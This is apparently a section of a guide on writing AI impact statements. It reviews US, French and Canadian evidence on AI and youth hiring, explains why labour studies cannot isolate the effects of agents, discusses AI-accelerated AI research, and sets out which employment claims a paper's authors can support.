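Remote work is the most interesting rival explanation. In *Is it AI or is it remote work that’s spiking youth unemployment?*, Dobson (2026) reports on research suggesting that working from home gives firms less reason to hire young people, because beginners are harder to train when nobody is in the office. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still found the gap after adjusting for remote work, but the two explanations are hard to separate because work that people can do entirely on a computer is also the easiest to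 give to an agent.

### Hiring in France and Canada

French evidence points in a similar direction. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, reports that since the end of 2022 firms have cut permanent hiring of young people more sharply in occupations exposed to generative AI. The study covers more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss for people aged 21 to 29 at 75,000 permanent contracts a year.

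Bergeaud and colleagues also found that fewer permanent contracts were ending, and that total employment changed no differently, to a statistically significant degree, at firms that used AI intensively than at other firms. A firm can hire fewer people without shrinking if fewer people leave. Suppose a firm with 1,000 employees normally loses 100 of them a year and hires 100 new ones. If only 80 leave and it hires only 80, it still has 1,000 employees. Nobody has lost a job, but the firm has hired 20 fewer people than it normally would.

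People staying in their jobs longer, rather than AI, could therefore explain part of the fall in hiring. But this can't easily explain why hiring fell more in occupations exposed to AI, unless people in those occupations have also become less likely to leave.

Statistics Canada, by contrast, found "no broad evidence" that AI had substantially reduced hiring or increased departures. Its study, reported in CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026), used labour force surveys of people aged 15 to 64 from January 2006 to August 2026. The economists compared how often people started and left jobs in the six months before November 2022 and the six months before August 2026.

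Their figures for workers aged 15 to 29 are hard to reconcile with a large effect from AI. The hiring rate fell from 4 to 3.3 percent in jobs with little exposure to AI, but only from 3.2 to 3 percent in jobs where AI could more easily replace people. If AI were the main reason that young Canadians struggle to find work, hiring should have fallen more in the second group.

Hiring in jobs that involve a lot of coding did fall, from 2.5 to 1.9 percent. But Tahsin Mehdi, one of the economists, pointed out that it had been above 5 percent around 2020 and 2021, so firms may have hired too many programmers during the pandemic and then adjusted. Mehdi also mentioned American tariffs, changes in immigration and rapid population growth, any of which could affect young people's chances.

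The Canadian result doesn't refute the American one, because the two studies compare different age groups. The Canadian group includes teenagers, and *The Weakest Link* (Royer and Tapp, 2026) found that teenagers account for much of the trouble in Canada's youth labour market. By the middle of 2026, more than 20 percent of Canadians aged 15 to 19 who wanted work were unemployed. Few teenagers work in offices, so their difficulties would lower hiring in jobs with little exposure to AI and could hide an AI effect among people in their twenties. Separate figures for Canadians aged 22 to 25 would help settle this.

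There is decent evidence that young people have done worse in exposed occupations in the United States and France, but weaker evidence that AI is the reason. An author who cites only the 19 percent gap leaves out the best counterexample.

### Why these studies can't isolate agents

None of these economists set out to measure the effect of agents, and they could not have done so with their methods. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* explains that such studies combine a measure of AI exposure or use with employment records by occupation. Exposure describes what a language model might do with a task, but doesn't show whether a firm gave the task to an agent, an employee asked a chatbot for help, or anyone used AI at all.

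The American data on automation have a similar problem. For their main results, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used figures that Anthropic published in March 2025, which cover only its consumer applications. A person who asks Claude to write a whole report and copies the result into a document has automated some work without using an agent.

The timing also suggests that agents explain at most part of the gap between young and older workers in the ADP data, which began to open at the start of 2023. Agents still failed at most of the *WebArena* tasks that year, so they can hardly have replaced many people. They may have helped widen the gap since July 2025, when coding agents became much more common, but chatbots also improved in those months.

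Comparing firms that use agents with firms that don't would be better, but it would not be simple. A firm that is growing fast or in trouble may be more likely to buy agents, and its hiring would have changed anyway. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention this difficulty for AI in general. They add that firms may change their hiring before they adopt anything, because they expect to need fewer people, and that the effects on one firm can extend to others. If an agent lets one accounting firm take customers from another, the first may hire while the second cuts jobs.

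### When the work is AI research

AI researchers are among the people whose work agents can now do, and this affects more than their own jobs. If agents speed up AI research, everyone will get better agents sooner, including employers of clerks.

OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) how often its agents completed the research tasks they were given without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

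Researchers chose which tasks to hand over, so the figures don't mean that agents can do 46 percent of a researcher's work. If researchers now give agents harder tasks than they did in March, agents have improved more than the doubling suggests. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, an unusually high cost that an accounts department would be unlikely to approve.

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the independent evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR had access to internal data and thought most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative, saying it could help other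 developers go faster.

Displacement is a poor description of this effect because a company with plenty more research to do may keep all its researchers and get more done. The concern is that other people have less time to adapt. A junior clerk who needs three years to retrain is worse off if agents improve as much in the next eighteen months as they would once have done in three years. Safety tests and rules can fall behind for the same reason. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to make safety rules compulsory.

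Faster research also changes how much risk a single paper adds. If another group would have published an equally good method four months later, and research now goes twice as fast, that group may publish only two months later, so the paper makes less difference by coming first. But if the paper's method makes agents better at research, it helps every later method arrive sooner. Authors who test agents on coding or machine-learning tasks therefore have a reason to discuss effects on research separately from effects on jobs.

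### What an author can truthfully say about jobs

In the American and French data, the fall in hiring of beginners is more visible than job losses among existing workers. The usual sentence in an impact statement, that agents "may displace workers", isn't false, but it mainly suggests people losing jobs they already have. A statement that reflected the evidence would also mention people who are about to start work.

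How much more an author can say depends on what the experiments measured. For a paper on the invoice agent, the position would be roughly this:

| Statement | Can the author make it? |
|---|---|
| "The agent closed 75 of 100 invoices without a person, up from 60." | Yes, if the experiments measured it |
| "Accounts clerks, often junior ones, do this work now." | Yes, after asking a few firms |
| "Young people's employment has lagged in occupations exposed to AI." | Yes for the United States, with a note that the cause is uncertain |
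| "Agents have reduced hiring." | No, because the studies don't separate agents from other AI |
| "This method will cost jobs." | No, because firms may not adopt it, or may find other work for the clerks |
| "This method will not affect employment." | No, for the same reasons |

A paper about trivia questions can support very little of this. Its authors could reasonably say only that they did not test the method on anyone's job.

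No labour study will ever trace a change in employment to one paper. Once a method is public, every firm can use it, so there is no unaffected group for comparison. Firms usually get the method as part of a product, along with many other changes, and the seller may not say which methods the product contains.

A single paper's effect would also be far too small to detect. Even if agents had caused the whole 19 percent gap, and only 100 papers were equally responsible, each paper would account for about 0.2 percentage points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' estimate for July 2025 was 13 percent by one method and 15 percent by another, and that 2-point difference is ten times as large as one paper's share.

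A firm could get closer to an answer by giving the new version of an agent to some departments, chosen at random, while the others kept the old one. After a year, it could compare hours worked and people hired in the two groups. That would show how one improvement affected work at one firm, but not whether the people the firm didn't hire found jobs elsewhere. Until someone runs such a trial, authors can correctly write that there is no evidence that their method has put anyone out of work, whether or not it has.
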